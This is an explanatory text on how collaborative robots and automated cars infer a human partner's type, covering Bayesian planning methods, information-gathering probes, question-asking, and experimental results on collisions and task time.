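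Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, the procedure that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy built on Harsanyi's types, plans in this way. Albrecht and colleagues define the value of the agent's action a after history H by two formulas that refer to each other:

E(a | H) = Σ P(θ | H) × Σ π(H, b, θ) × Q(a, b | H)

Q(a, b | H) = Σ T(s, a, b, s′) × [u(s, a, b) + γ × max E(a′ | H′)]

The first formula sums over the partner's types θ and its possible actions b. The second sums over the states s′ that could follow, each with probability T. Here u is the immediate payoff, γ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later payoffs, and H′ is the history with a, b and s′ added to the end. As an algorithm:

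1. List every combination of an action by the agent and an action by the partner.
2. Weight each of the partner's actions by how likely each type is to take it, and each type by the current belief.
3. For each combination, imagine that it has happened. Add it to the history, update the belief as if the agent had really seen it, and repeat from step 1 until the task ends or the search reaches a fixed depth.
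4. Add up the payoffs along each imagined future and take the action with the best expected total. If several are equally good, choose among them at random.

Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination differs from QMDP in step 3. Both methods average over types and choose the best next action, but in opposite orders. QMDP finds the best action for each type and then averages the results. If the robot learns nothing from hanging back, that gives (0 + 4)/2 = 2 seconds. Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination first averages each action's result over the types and then picks the best action. For the step after hanging back, it compares an average of 10 seconds for going with 4 for waiting, and gets 4.

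Albrecht and colleagues note that an agent using this procedure needs no separate rule for exploring, because its lookahead already accounts for what each action may reveal. This depends on the agent looking far enough ahead and on the partner's true type being in the set. They suggest that deliberate exploration may still help if the agent learns new types during play or can plan only a few steps ahead.

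The disadvantage is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of players, actions and states. If the robot and its partner have two actions each, there are four combinations per step and just over a million sequences of ten steps. A second partner raises that to about a billion. POMDPs in general are no easier, and are *PSPACE-complete* even with a limited number of steps. This means they are as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and computer scientists do not expect to find a fast exact method for all of them.

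Practical planners therefore sample. Sunberg and Kochenderfer use POMCPOW, which builds a tree of possible futures by simulation. It simulates actions more often if they have looked promising so far, and it considers only a few possible observations at first, adding others gradually. Each point in the tree holds a small weighted sample of the other drivers' possible types at that stage. The car runs 1,000 simulations for each decision, each covering up to 40 steps, or 30 seconds of driving. When Sunberg and Kochenderfer published their study, nobody had proved that POMCPOW converges to the best possible plan.

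### Plans that branch on what the partner reveals

Planning over future beliefs produces a tree of instructions instead of a single path. At the crossing, with one check still to come and a clash counted as 20 seconds lost, the best tree is "keep approaching, then go if the partner slows and stop if it doesn't". It loses 3.4 seconds on average. The best plan without a branch is to wait, which loses 4 seconds. The check therefore saves 0.6 seconds on average, and a robot that has to delay by more than that to get it should wait instead.

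A branching plan works only if its first actions keep every branch possible. The robot must approach slowly enough that it can still stop after the check. Otherwise, it is committed to going before it checks.

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes an assistive arm that plans without knowing whether its user will adapt. A person steers the arm with a joystick towards the left of two bottles, while the robot prefers the right one, perhaps because it is heavier and should go into the bin first. The robot first moves straight ahead, which makes progress towards both bottles. If the person keeps pushing left, the robot infers that they won't adapt and goes left. If the person starts to follow the robot's movement, it guides them to the right. The team's table-carrying robot used a similar tree, which branched each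 time the person insisted or gave way.

The planner saves computation by separating what the robot can see from what it can't. With 100 possible positions and five levels of adaptability, a standard POMDP planner would keep a belief over 500 combinations. Since the robot knows the position, this planner needs a belief over only the five levels. Using a short list of types also saves computation. In pilot studies, people could finish a task in a very large number of ways but followed only a few dominant strategies, so a short list covered most people.

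### Actions that test the partner

Full planning finds useful tests of the partner's type if it searches deeply enough, but it is often too slow. A faster approach is to reward the robot directly for learning about its partner. In 1999, Carmel and Markovitch studied how an agent should explore in repeated games against an opponent of unknown type. For cars, the approach goes back to Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, who wanted a car to nudge towards the next lane, as human drivers do, to see whether anyone would let it in (*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, 2016).

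They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, H(b) = −Σ b(θ) × log b(θ), which is highest when all types are equally likely and zero when one is certain. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. At the crossing, even odds have an entropy of 1 bit. A slowdown reduces it to 0.54 and a held speed to 0.81, so one check removes 0.30 bits on average. At each step the car chooses the actions that maximise

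H(belief now) − H(belief afterwards) + λ × (progress and safety)

over a short horizon, where λ sets how much the driving itself counts. To predict what the belief will be afterwards, the car needs a model of how each type reacts. The researchers learned one from recorded driving in a simulator, then made a distracted version that cares less about avoiding collisions. The model treats the driver as if they knew the car's next few moves in advance. A real driver finds out only when the car moves, and will probably react later than the model predicts.

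The car generated three tests for telling attentive drivers from distracted ones. It nudged into the driver's lane, braked lightly in front of the driver, and inched into a junction. Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. For both kinds of driving, the car's estimates were more accurate when it tested the drivers than when it only watched them. Watching alone sometimes produced the wrong answer. At the junction, for example, a car that only avoids collisions stays where it is, which gives the driver nothing to react to.

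This is reasonable evidence that probing speeds up inference, although the study had only eight young drivers, who faced no physical danger in the simulator. It measured the accuracy of the belief and did not show that the car drove better afterwards.

### Testing a crowd

Optimising a test for one driver is already slow. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, put the earlier method at about 0.3 seconds per decision with one person. They wanted a robot to estimate the personalities of everyone in a crowd, with the diagnosis of autism as a possible later use. Their robot describes each person by three traits from the psychologist Hans Eysenck's model of personality, and keeps a belief over a limited number of representative personalities. It then plans as follows:

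1. Sample a set of smooth paths for the robot.
2. For each path, use a neural network to predict how everyone nearby would move, assuming that each person has the average personality under the current belief.
3. Work out what the robot would believe about each person afterwards.
4. Score the path by its progress, its distance from people and the total entropy it removes.
5. Take the first step of the best path, then plan again.

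Planning for the average person in step 2 is faster but somewhat less accurate. The robot took 0.075 seconds per decision with one person, 0.19 with ten and 0.46 with 30. It gains nothing from people whose types it has already inferred, so it heads for people whose types are still uncertain, without any instruction to seek them out.

In simulation, probing reduced the error in estimated personality by 29.2% on average and the remaining uncertainty by 79.9%, compared with a robot that only watched. Probing helped most where people rarely met. With one person in a ring-shaped corridor, the error was 1.7 with probing and 3.5 without. With 100 people, who constantly had to avoid each other, the error was 1.8 with probing and 2.1 without.

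The results with people were weaker. Twenty volunteers each steered a dot through a simulated crowd, and the robot sorted them into "active or aggressive" and "shy or tense". It agreed with a personality questionnaire 70% of the time, compared with 55% if it had called everyone active. Learning was also slow. In one simulated example, the belief in the right personality came close to 1 only after 15,000 time steps. That is too slow for a car at a junction, though a robot that shares a building with the same people every day could wait that long.

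### Leaving the revealing choice to the partner

An agent can test its guess about a partner's type without provoking the partner. In the 30-recipe kitchen of Ghose and colleagues, the robot steers the person towards a critical decision point by doing the jobs that recipes have in common, such as fetching water and a spoon. These items are probably still useful if the robot's guess about the meal is wrong.

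Before each move, the robot simulates sequences of alternating actions by itself and the person. It scores each sequence by how many recipes it remains compatible with and how much it would change the robot's belief. Computation grows exponentially with search depth, so the robot considers only the five most likely actions at each step and looks four steps ahead, which gives at most 625 sequences.

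A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody did anything unnecessary. With simulated cooks, the methods added this many steps:

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steering with the full history of actions | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| Steering without the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which infers the goal and helps with it | 11.0 |

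Maximising information gain did badly because a robot can become more certain of a wrong guess. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, the person wanted a kale and tomato smoothie, but the information-maximising robot fetched an onion. It wasted seven steps on that meal, while the steering robot wasted one. In a test by Ghose and colleagues, both parts of the score mattered. When the robot scored actions only by whether they stayed compatible with many recipes, it guessed the meal well but wasted steps on generic jobs. When it scored them only by how much they changed its belief, it wasted fewer steps but guessed poorly.

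The difference in extra steps is large, and some of it would probably remain in a fairer comparison, but the conditions favoured the new method. The simulated cooks followed the same recipe structures that had supplied the training data for the robot's goal predictor, and they never made mistakes or changed plans. Bayesian Delegation was designed for partners who act at the same time, and in this turn-based version it looked only two actions ahead. In the two demonstrations with the real arm, the cook was one of the researchers.

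The same idea worked against an opponent. In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot seeker showed itself to make the hider run towards a point where its possible escape routes split. The seeker then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. With real robots, it caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. Exploring at random took 39 steps longer, and chasing the hider whenever it was visible took 24 steps longer. A researcher drove the hider, following one of six strategies already in the seeker's list.

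### Asking

Asking the partner a question is the most direct test of its type, but it takes time and attention. Ghose and colleagues point out that the answer can also leave many details unspecified. A person who asks for oatmeal hasn't said whether they want milk or water, or which toppings, and a robot that asks about each detail becomes a burden.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, built a search-and-rescue drone that asks only when an answer could change its plan. It first finds every route that might be the best one, depending on which uncertain obstacles it can pass. It then works out the cheapest order of questions:

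V(s) = min over U of [λ₁ + |U| × λ₂ + expected V after the answers]

Here s is the information the drone has, U is the set of obstacles to ask about next, λ₁ is the penalty for interrupting the person, and λ₂ is the penalty for checking each obstacle. V is zero once only one route remains. In one example, the drone must deliver medicine past a fire, a net and some smoke. It asks about the fire and the smoke first, because the fire is probably impassable, and if it is, the net is unlikely to matter. It never asks about a box that is on none of the candidate routes.

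This policy reduced the cost of interaction by 51.9% compared with the baseline methods, and the drone still completed every task. The calculation is exact, so it is practical only for a few obstacles. Each obstacle can be passable, impassable or unknown, which gives 27 states of knowledge for three obstacles and 59,049 for ten.

Fang and colleagues apply the formula to obstacles, but the principle carries over to a partner's type. Suppose the robot at the crossing could ask its partner and trust the answer, and a clash costs 400 seconds. The answer is worth the difference between the robot's expected cost without it and with it:

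| Slowdowns seen | Entropy (bits) | Value of an honest answer (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.2 |

The question is worth most after two slowdowns, when the robot is 98% sure that the partner is yielding but still has to wait. The answer would almost certainly let it proceed. A robot that values only reducing entropy would prefer to ask at the start, when the answer is worth about half as much. Similarly, a single physical check removes 0.30 bits of entropy, but at this clash cost it can't change what the robot does unless more checks follow.

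All of these values assume that the partner answers honestly, but a yielding partner at the crossing gains by claiming that it will insist. If every yielding partner does this, the answer has no value. The drone's operator has no such reason to lie. When talking isn't practical, the drone uses its human teammate's distance and direction to guess which job they are heading for, and changes its own target only once it is confident enough. This method predicted the person's target correctly 74.3% of the time on average and shortened the task by 25.4%.

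### When the test itself is dangerous

Fetching a spoon puts nobody at risk, but inching in front of a car might. Suppose that when the robot edges forward, an insisting partner hits it with probability r. Half of all partners insist, so with a clash cost of 20 seconds the test adds 10 × r seconds to the average cost. If the partner's reaction is as informative as one ordinary check, the test is worth 0.6 seconds, so r has to be below 6%. With a clash cost of 400 seconds, even a test that reveals the type for certain is worth only 2 seconds, so r has to be below 1%. Cars have the most to lose from a wrong guess about a partner, but the same high clash cost limits them to tests with very little risk of a collision.

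The test is also most dangerous with the drivers it is meant to find. An attentive driver sees the car brake and slows down, but a distracted driver may run into the back of the car. In the study by Sadigh and colleagues, once the driver seemed distracted, the car returned to its own lane, braked less, or backed out of the junction. But it could do this only after the test had begun, which may be too late if the driver looks down at a phone for two seconds.

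People are not very good at probing a partner safely. Ji and colleagues asked their 20 volunteers to find out another agent's personality by moving around it for 50 seconds. All of them approached the agent, much as the robot does, and 40% collided with it more than three times. The robot had no collisions in simulation, but this is weak evidence about real crowds because the simulated people also used a network trained to avoid collisions and moved out of the robot's way.

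Testing a partner can also change how it behaves. Sadigh and colleagues warn that a defensive driver may become more aggressive when a car probes them. They did not study whether people accept being tested. Ji and colleagues made their robot less assertive for the game with volunteers, and 16 of the 20 then said that no agent behaved unacceptably.

Testing a partner to learn its type can permanently change how it behaves. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the partner may retaliate forever after a single defection, with probability 0.1 or 0.5 depending on its type. If an agent considers both types equally likely, defecting once to learn the type has a 30% chance of ending cooperation permanently. The information would also be useless, because cooperating avoids retaliation from either type. An agent that plans many rounds ahead can anticipate this loss, but one that plans a single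 round ahead considers only the immediate reward from defecting.

Sadigh and colleagues' car scores actions by adding expected information and safety, so enough information can outweigh some extra risk. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's planner instead chooses only from actions that don't lead to a crash in their model, however much information the excluded actions would provide.

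## Measured effects on collisions and task time

In principle, an agent that infers its partner's type can be faster than a cautious agent and safer than an assertive one. Few experiments measure both speed and safety. Of those that do, the most direct test of this idea gave a good result with simulated partners but a bad one with people.

### Two arms at one table

Bansal and colleagues study "parallel play", a term from child psychology for children who play beside each other instead of together. They use two simulated arms, each with its own object to move, and neither gains anything by helping the other. One arm is the robot, and either a program or a person controls the other simulated arm.

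The robot plans as follows:

1. It samples seven paths for each arm and adds an eighth option, staying still. This gives 64 combinations.
2. It simulates every combination. An arm's cost is the time it takes to reach its goal, or infinity if the arms collide.
3. It finds the combinations that are Nash equilibria and discards any that is worse for both arms than another equilibrium.
4. It gives each remaining equilibrium a probability, picks the most probable one and starts on its own part of it.
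5. After a short time it records what both arms did and plans again.

The probability in step 4 is the product of two numbers. The first comes from a norm that favours the arm with the shortest clear path:

P_norm(a) ∝ exp(−50 × time taken by whichever arm finishes first in a)

The second comes from the robot's belief about its partner's personality. One of the two possible personalities heads for equilibria that favour the partner, and the other for equilibria that favour the robot. The robot starts with equal probabilities, then compares the movements so far with each equilibrium it computed at the start and gives more weight to those they resemble. If the partner has been moving as it would in an equilibrium where it goes first, the robot's belief shifts towards the first personality.

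As the arms move, the equilibria from the start stop being available, and the robot has to choose among new ones. It needs its partner's personality to apply the evidence from the old equilibria to the new ones.

The norm can easily outweigh this evidence. Suppose the robot gives odds of 3 to 1 that its partner favours itself. If times are in seconds and the robot's clear path is 0.05 seconds shorter than the partner's, the norm favours the robot by exp(50 × 0.05), or about 12 to 1, so the robot still goes first. Inference therefore matters most when the two arms are almost equally close to their goals, or when the partner's behaviour is very strong evidence of its type.

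### Thirty trials with simulated partners

Bansal and colleagues compared their robot arm, which infers its partner's type, with arms that each followed one of three rules. A defensive arm picks the path with the best worst case, which often means waiting. A selfish arm picks the equilibrium that is quickest for itself. A norm-following arm uses the norm alone. They ran 30 trials with objects in random positions, and in each trial the robot's partner was a program that followed one of these three rules, chosen at random.

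| Robot | Safety stops | Time to complete the task |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Fewest | Longest |
| Selfish | Most | Short |
| Norm-following | Fewer than selfish | About the same as selfish |
| Inferring | Fewer than norm-following | Slightly shorter than selfish |

The paper's abstract reports "less than half the number of collisions" and a shorter task time compared with "the best baseline", but the paper never names that baseline. It must be either the selfish robot or the norm-following robot, because the defensive robot had the fewest stops of all. Halving the selfish robot's stops would be unsurprising, since that robot relies on its partner to get out of the way. The result would be good evidence for inference if the baseline were the norm-following robot, which uses the same norm as the inferring robot and lacks only the belief about its partner.

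The paper clearly supports only the narrower result that the inferring robot had the fewest stops among robots of similar speed. A robot that habitually gave way was safer still. With thirty trials, there were only about ten with each kind of partner. The averages depend on this mix, because a selfish robot looks much better if most of its partners are defensive.

### The same robot with six people

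Before testing the robot with people, the team ran a four-person pilot in which humans controlled both arms. One person acted naturally throughout, while the other three were told to act naturally, selfishly or defensively. The pairs took about the same total time with a selfish participant as with a defensive one. They also needed far fewer safety stops than the simulated pairs.

Six people from a university campus then used a gamepad to control an arm next to the robot. Each person did six trials with each of the defensive, selfish and inferring robots, in varying order. The team did not test the norm-following robot with people. The team predicted that the inferring robot would have significantly fewer collisions than the selfish robot and would finish sooner than the defensive one.

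As predicted, the defensive robot took 36.2% longer than the selfish one to complete the whole task, and the inferring robot was about as fast as the selfish one. Contrary to the prediction about safety, the inferring robot had the most safety stops, while the selfish and defensive robots had similarly few. Two people acting naturally had the fewest stops of any pairing, so the abstract's claim that the inferring robot performs much like a human in this task is true of its speed but not of its safety stops.

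The pilot had only six participants, so the researchers ran no significance tests, and one or two unusual people could have reversed the ranking. The pilot therefore does not show that inference makes a robot less safe around people, but it does make the simulated result a poor guide to what would happen with real people.

### Learning to avoid a predictable robot

Bansal and colleagues suggest two explanations for the extra stops. The first is that people learned to avoid the selfish and defensive robots. Safety stops with those robots became less frequent over the six trials, while stops with the inferring robot increased at first and then levelled off.

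This is plausible because people can learn to always wait for the selfish robot and always go ahead of the defensive one. An inferring robot bases its choice on what the person does, so the person has no fixed behaviour to learn. Both may also change course at once, as some pairs did in Nikolaidis and colleagues' pilot.

The pilot also made learning easy because the objects stayed in the same places throughout, so a response that worked once would work again. In the simulated trials, the positions were random and the partners followed fixed rules, so nobody could learn to avoid the selfish robot.

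If learning is the whole explanation, the inferring robot should do better than the selfish one in the first trial, before anyone has adapted, and with strangers it meets only once. A larger study could test this.

The second explanation is that the robot could act faster than a person with a gamepad, even though both arms had the same maximum speed. People may have learned after a few trials that it was easier to let the selfish robot finish first. Speed alone can't explain the difference between the robots, since all three had this advantage. But it may have made the inferring robot's changes of plan harder to deal with, because people had little time to react.

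The robot may also have misread people. It compared their movements with paths from a planner, and someone nudging an arm in one of eight directions may not follow any of those paths closely. The paper does not report how accurate the robot's beliefs about people were, so the pilot can't rule this out.

Even if people learn to avoid a selfish robot, they lose time waiting. People had their shortest task times with the defensive robot. Bansal and colleagues doubt that anyone would want a selfish robot as a real workmate. The selfish robot's safety also depends on every partner having learned to give way.

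A designer could try to make the robot steadier while keeping the benefits of inference. Fang and colleagues' drone changes its target only once it is confident enough, which stops it from switching back and forth. This should make the drone easier for people to anticipate, but it will take longer to correct a wrong first guess.

### What a wrong guess costs in seconds

Liu and colleagues used a much larger sample to measure how much time a robot loses when it must infer its partner's goal instead of knowing it. Their 196 participants each completed 45 rounds online. In each round, the participant and an on-screen robot had to finish five or six jobs as fast as possible, including some that needed both of them at once. Everyone worked with a fixed robot, which changed its plan only when the plan became impossible, and a reactive robot, which replanned each time the person reached a job. Half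 of the participants also worked with the inferring robot, which replanned while the person was still moving. The other half also worked with a robot that received the person's choice from the program straight away.

| Robot | Time per round compared with the reactive robot | Competed with the person for the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.52 s slower | 18.1% |
| Reactive | – | 14.6% |
| Inferring | 0.47 s faster | 8.6% |
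| Told the goal | 0.69 s faster | 1.5% |

The two predictive robots planned in the same way and differed only in how they learned the goal, so the 0.22-second difference between their savings is the time lost to imperfect inference. Comparing the two robots directly gives a difference of 0.34 seconds, but different people used each one, and those whose robot knew the goal also seem to have been about 0.12 seconds faster with the reactive robot. Measuring each predictive robot against the reactive robot that the same people used removes this difference, so 0.22 seconds is the better estimate.

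The robot's inferred goal was wrong about 27% of the time, ranging from 15% to 41% depending on the layout of the jobs. These errors lost about a third of the 0.69 seconds that perfect knowledge would have saved. For each 10% of the time that the robot's belief was wrong, the round took about 0.08 seconds longer. Errors added little time because the robot corrected its course as soon as its belief changed, and until then it had moved only a short way towards the wrong job.

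The exact figures depend on the researchers' design choices. They moved the person's figure along a path that first curved to one side, because the robot would almost never have made a mistake on a straight path. They also chose layouts in which they expected the inferring and reactive robots to perform very differently, with some layouts favouring each. They stopped the clock while participants chose their next job, so the task times exclude the time spent choosing.

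No one could collide in this task, but the last column of the table shows how often the two sides competed for the same job. Inference achieved 68% of the time saving that perfect knowledge would have brought, but only 46% of the reduction in this competition. Competing for a job on a screen wastes a little effort, but at a real workbench it could mean that a robot's gripper and a person's hand reach for the same object. A robot that loses almost no time to wrong guesses may therefore still cause many of the conflicts its designer wants to prevent.

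### Choosing from a library of policies

A robot can also use its belief to choose between complete, prepared policies. *Anticipatory Bayesian Policy Selection for Online Adaptation of Collaborative Robots* (Görür, Rosman and Albayrak, 2019) tests this in a simulated factory. A worker takes products off a conveyor belt, inspects them and puts them in containers, while the robot decides whether and when to help. A worker who doesn't want help makes a stop gesture, which the researchers count as a warning. If nobody handles a product in time, it falls into a bin and the task fails.

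The type set has 16 kinds of worker, who differ in expertise, stamina, attention and willingness to collaborate. The library has 20 policies, each computed for a different model of a worker. The researchers first ran every policy with every type for 50 tasks, or 16,000 tasks in total, to learn how each type behaves and how well each policy works with it. The robot then faces an unknown worker:

1. It starts with equal probabilities for all 16 types.
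2. It chooses the policy that is most likely to beat the best result it currently expects.
3. It follows this policy for a whole task and records signals such as whether the worker looked around, failed to lift the product or gave a warning.
4. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule and returns to step 2.

In the main test, the robot worked with ten new workers whose characteristics did not exactly match any of the 16 types. The researchers changed the worker every 30 tasks without telling the robot. They compared this robot with one that always used the policy with the best overall record.

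| | Policy selection | Best single policy |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in 300 tasks | 31 | 75.2 |
| Tasks completed | 92% | 84% |
| Average time per task | 26.0 s | 30.5 s |

Selecting policies improved all three measures, although a warning here means unwanted help, not necessarily danger. With two workers who disliked help, the adaptive robot was slower than the single-policy robot because it waited for them to manage alone. The single-policy robot took over and finished sooner, but most of those tasks failed, so comparing only time would have ranked the two robots incorrectly for these workers.

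In a separate test, the robot needed about six tasks with a new worker to perform as well as the best policy for that worker. At 26 seconds per task, this takes under three minutes, a small delay in a factory. The robot is likely to annoy people mostly during those first tasks, and in this simulation workers became less willing to collaborate each time it interfered.

The statistical tests make the evidence look stronger than it is because they treat 300 tasks as separate observations. The tasks involve only ten workers, and consecutive tasks with the same worker are bound to be similar. The new workers, described as "unknown", were not on the robot's list, but the same kind of program produced both groups by varying the same four traits. The results therefore don't show what the robot would do with someone who differs in a way the designers had not thought of.

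### Recent studies with people

Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026), in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured task time and how close the person and robot were to each other, using a real robot arm and 32 people. The person opens a vice and clamps a workpiece in it while the robot mixes paint from a left tray and a right tray. Either the person or the robot then brushes on the paint. The robot must choose its first tray before it can see which hand the person will clamp with. If the person uses their left hand, a robot at the left tray will be in the way.

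After every round, the robot updates its estimate of where the person moves and how long each job takes them. In a demonstration with a left-handed person doing the clamping, the robot's behaviour in the first round depended on how heavily the designers penalised closeness to the person. With a low penalty, it picked an order at random and sometimes got in the way, while a very high penalty made it stand still while the person clamped. Once it had learned which hand the person used, it took paint from the left tray while the person was still opening the vice. It then neither interfered nor waited, so it no longer had to trade safety for speed.

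In the main study, each person did seven rounds with four versions of the robot, which learned the person's movements, their timing, both or neither. From the first round to the last three, learning movements significantly reduced the penalty for closeness, and learning timing significantly reduced the penalty for time. People also preferred the versions that learned their movements and complained less that those versions got in their way.

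This is the best evidence so far that learning about a person can improve both measures, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had trained participants to clamp with a particular hand and to brush quickly or slowly until they did so consistently, so their habits were stable and of the kind the robot was built to learn. The robot also changed its plan only between rounds, whereas Bansal and colleagues' robot changed course mid-encounter, which may be partly why people found this one easier to work around. The study scored closeness and did not count collisions.

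*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports collision counts from an experiment in which ten pairs of people drove in virtual reality. One car joined a highway from a ramp while the other was already on it. In half of the trials, a computer controlled the other car without the participants' knowledge. Its controller, based on work by Sadigh and colleagues, predicts how the human driver will respond and uses that prediction to plan.

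There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the automated car and 3 in 400 trials between human drivers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the drivers seemed to find the automated car harder to understand. They spent significantly longer looking at it and felt safe less often after merging. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of some colours drove differently, and one described "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour". Seven of the 13 became more cautious in response and five tried to get ahead of the car, so a controller that treats all drivers alike will be wrong about one of these groups.

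This study tested a controller that predicts people's reactions without inferring their type, so it is only indirect evidence about inference. It does support the idea that a car can account for its partner's behaviour and still be hard for that partner to predict.

People don't always struggle with adaptive partners. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played Overcooked with several agents, including one that uses the record of earlier games to adapt to its partner. That agent kept the advantage it had shown with simulated partners, and participants mentioned its adaptation more often than any other agent's, though such comments were rare (9 of 144 responses). However, collisions in Overcooked hurt nobody, and both players share the same goal, so a partner who understands the agent benefits from helping it.

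How safe people feel around a robot can depend more on their control over it than on how accurately it infers their intentions. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) compared a robot arm that tracks a person's intentions with simpler versions. Participants felt safer with a version that moved only under their control, and one explained that the robot "wasn't moving on its own".

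### How the design of a study affects its result

The studies that combine inference with a measure of time or interference differ in ways that could change their conclusions.

| Task | Partners | Is the true type in the type set? | Measure of interference | What interference does to task time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, simulation | Three programs | Approximately | Safety stops | Nothing |
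| Two arms, pilot | 6 people | Unknown | Safety stops | Nothing |
| Jobs on a screen | 196 people | Yes | Competing for a job | Wastes movement |
| Conveyor belt | Simulated workers | No, but similar types are | Warnings | Robot abandons its action |
| Mixing paint | 32 people | Yes, after training | Closeness | Robot detours or waits |

Simulated partners can make inference look more useful than it is. In both of Bansal and colleagues' pilots, people avoided collisions much better than the simulated partners did, which left fewer stops for inference to prevent. Scarì and colleagues point out similar problems in driving research, where many studies replay recorded cars, which can't react to the automated car, and others use simple driver models known to misrepresent people. Sunberg and colleagues' freeway studies also rely on simulated drivers. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum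 Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) found, again with simulated partners, that a robot lowered everyone's costs by inferring which equilibrium the others were aiming for.

Simulation is still useful because it allows thousands of trials and collisions without injuries. It can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether people meet those assumptions. Bansal and colleagues' pilot suggests that the ranking of methods can reverse when people don't meet them.

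In most of these studies, the robot's set of types also fits its partners. Liu and colleagues' participants could only head for jobs on the screen, and the simulated cooks of Ghose and colleagues always wanted one of the 30 meals the robot knew. The conveyor belt experiment is a partial exception. None of the studies in the table deliberately gave the robot a partner whose behaviour was far from every type in its set, so their results describe inference under good conditions.

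Stops took no time in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, so the task times may make robots that stop often look faster than they would be in practice. If the selfish arm needs 20 seconds for the task, the defensive arm needs about 27, going by the 36.2% difference in the pilot. A robot as fast as the selfish arm would lose this lead if safety stops delayed it by 7 seconds per task. The inferring robot had the most stops, so its speed with people may be an artefact of stops taking no time.

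Real collaborative robots lose time in this way because their safety systems slow them down when someone comes near. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that learns which situations lead to these slowdowns and chooses its next task accordingly. For such a robot, keeping clear of people also saves time, so a method that reduces interference is more likely to reduce both collisions and task time than it would be in a simulator where stopping adds no time.

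## What it costs to act on the wrong type

In most of the experiments so far, the partner was one of the types the robot knew, or close to one. A robot can still act on the wrong type, because an insisting partner sometimes slows down for its own reasons. This error is called *misclassification*, where the true type is in the type set but the evidence favors another. In *misspecification*, no type in the set describes the partner correctly, so the robot is wrong whichever one it chooses.

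A robot with the right set of types can still misclassify a partner, but it can predict how often it will do so. Suppose half of all partners at the crossing yield, half insist, and the robot's likelihoods are accurate. Of the partners who slow down at all three checks, an average of one in 344 is insisting. The robot's belief in "insisting" is then 0.3%, so it is wrong about as often as its belief implies, and another check would make its mistakes rarer. With a misspecified type set, the robot can be wrong far more often than its belief implies, and further observations can make it more confident without making it more accurate.

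### Clashes and needless waits

A robot that mistakes a yielding partner for an insisting one waits when it could have gone. If it makes the opposite mistake, it goes when it should have waited. The table gives the loss that a correct guess would have avoided.

| Mistake | If C = 20 | If C = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a partner who would have yielded | 4 s | 4 s |
| Going in front of a partner who insists | 16 s | 396 s |

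When a clash counts as 400 seconds, one clash is as bad as 99 needless waits, so the robot has to be 99% sure before it goes.

A designer who compares programs only by recognition rate would miss this difference. Suppose two programs each classify 95 out of 100 partners correctly. If one program's five mistakes are all needless waits and the other's are all clashes, the first program loses 20 seconds in total and the second loses 1,980.

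Needless waiting does little harm only if the robot can wait safely. The 4 seconds don't account for the risk to anyone following close behind. In April 2024, two test vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, braked harder than necessary, and motorcycles rear-ended them. One was reacting to a cyclist alongside it. The other had wrongly anticipated a collision with the motorcycle that then hit it.

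Early accident figures for automated cars also suggest that a car can be legally blameless and still hard for other drivers to deal with. Sunberg and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis in which such cars had driven over 1.2 million miles without being legally responsible for any accident. Their accident rate was still higher than that of ordinary cars in the United States, because other people were responsible for accidents with them. Those miles are too few for a precise rate, and the cars have changed since.

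### When a wrong type does no harm

An error about the type matters only if it changes what the agent does. A robot that mistakes the loaded lorry for an insisting driver still waits, which is correct. With C = 400, a robot also correctly waits if it estimates the chance of an insisting partner at 30% when it is really 60%.

Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which every type the agent considers is wrong and the agent still succeeds. The partner alternates between two actions, left and right, starting with left. The agent considers one type that always plays right and another that repeats the sequence left, right, right. Each type predicts the partner's action correctly only about half the time. If the task is to choose the same action as the partner once, the agent finishes by the second round whatever it believes, because both types correctly predict that the partner will play right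 in that round.

Now suppose the agent considers only a type that alternates starting with right. It expects right when the partner plays left, and left when the partner plays right. It therefore picks the wrong action every time, each time expecting to finish the task. It cannot correct the mistake because it has no other type to consider. Albrecht and colleagues call a type set *critical* if it can trap the agent in a cycle like this, where the agent keeps choosing actions that it wrongly expects to work, while other actions would work.

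They then compare the agent with an ideal one that always knows its partner's type, and prove what the agent with wrong types can still achieve:

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| It has some chance of finishing if the ideal agent does | Every action it chooses really could lead to the end of the task |
| It is certain to finish if the ideal agent is | It moves only into states that the ideal agent might also move into |
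| It is as likely to finish as the ideal agent | It chooses only actions that the ideal agent might have chosen |
| It is as likely to finish within any given time | The two agents' progress matches, state by state |

The first three guarantees also require that the type set is not critical. The third holds exactly if the agent cares only about finishing, not about how soon. If the agent prefers to finish early, its chance of finishing can differ from the ideal agent's, but only within the range that the ideal agent's equally good choices allow.

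The condition for the fourth guarantee is a *probabilistic bisimulation*, a way to sort the states into groups so that, from any group, both agents move to each of the other groups with the same probability. Finished and unfinished states must be in different groups. The two agents can take different actions and pass through different states, as long as the groups match. This is less demanding than having the right types, and software for verifying other systems can already check it.

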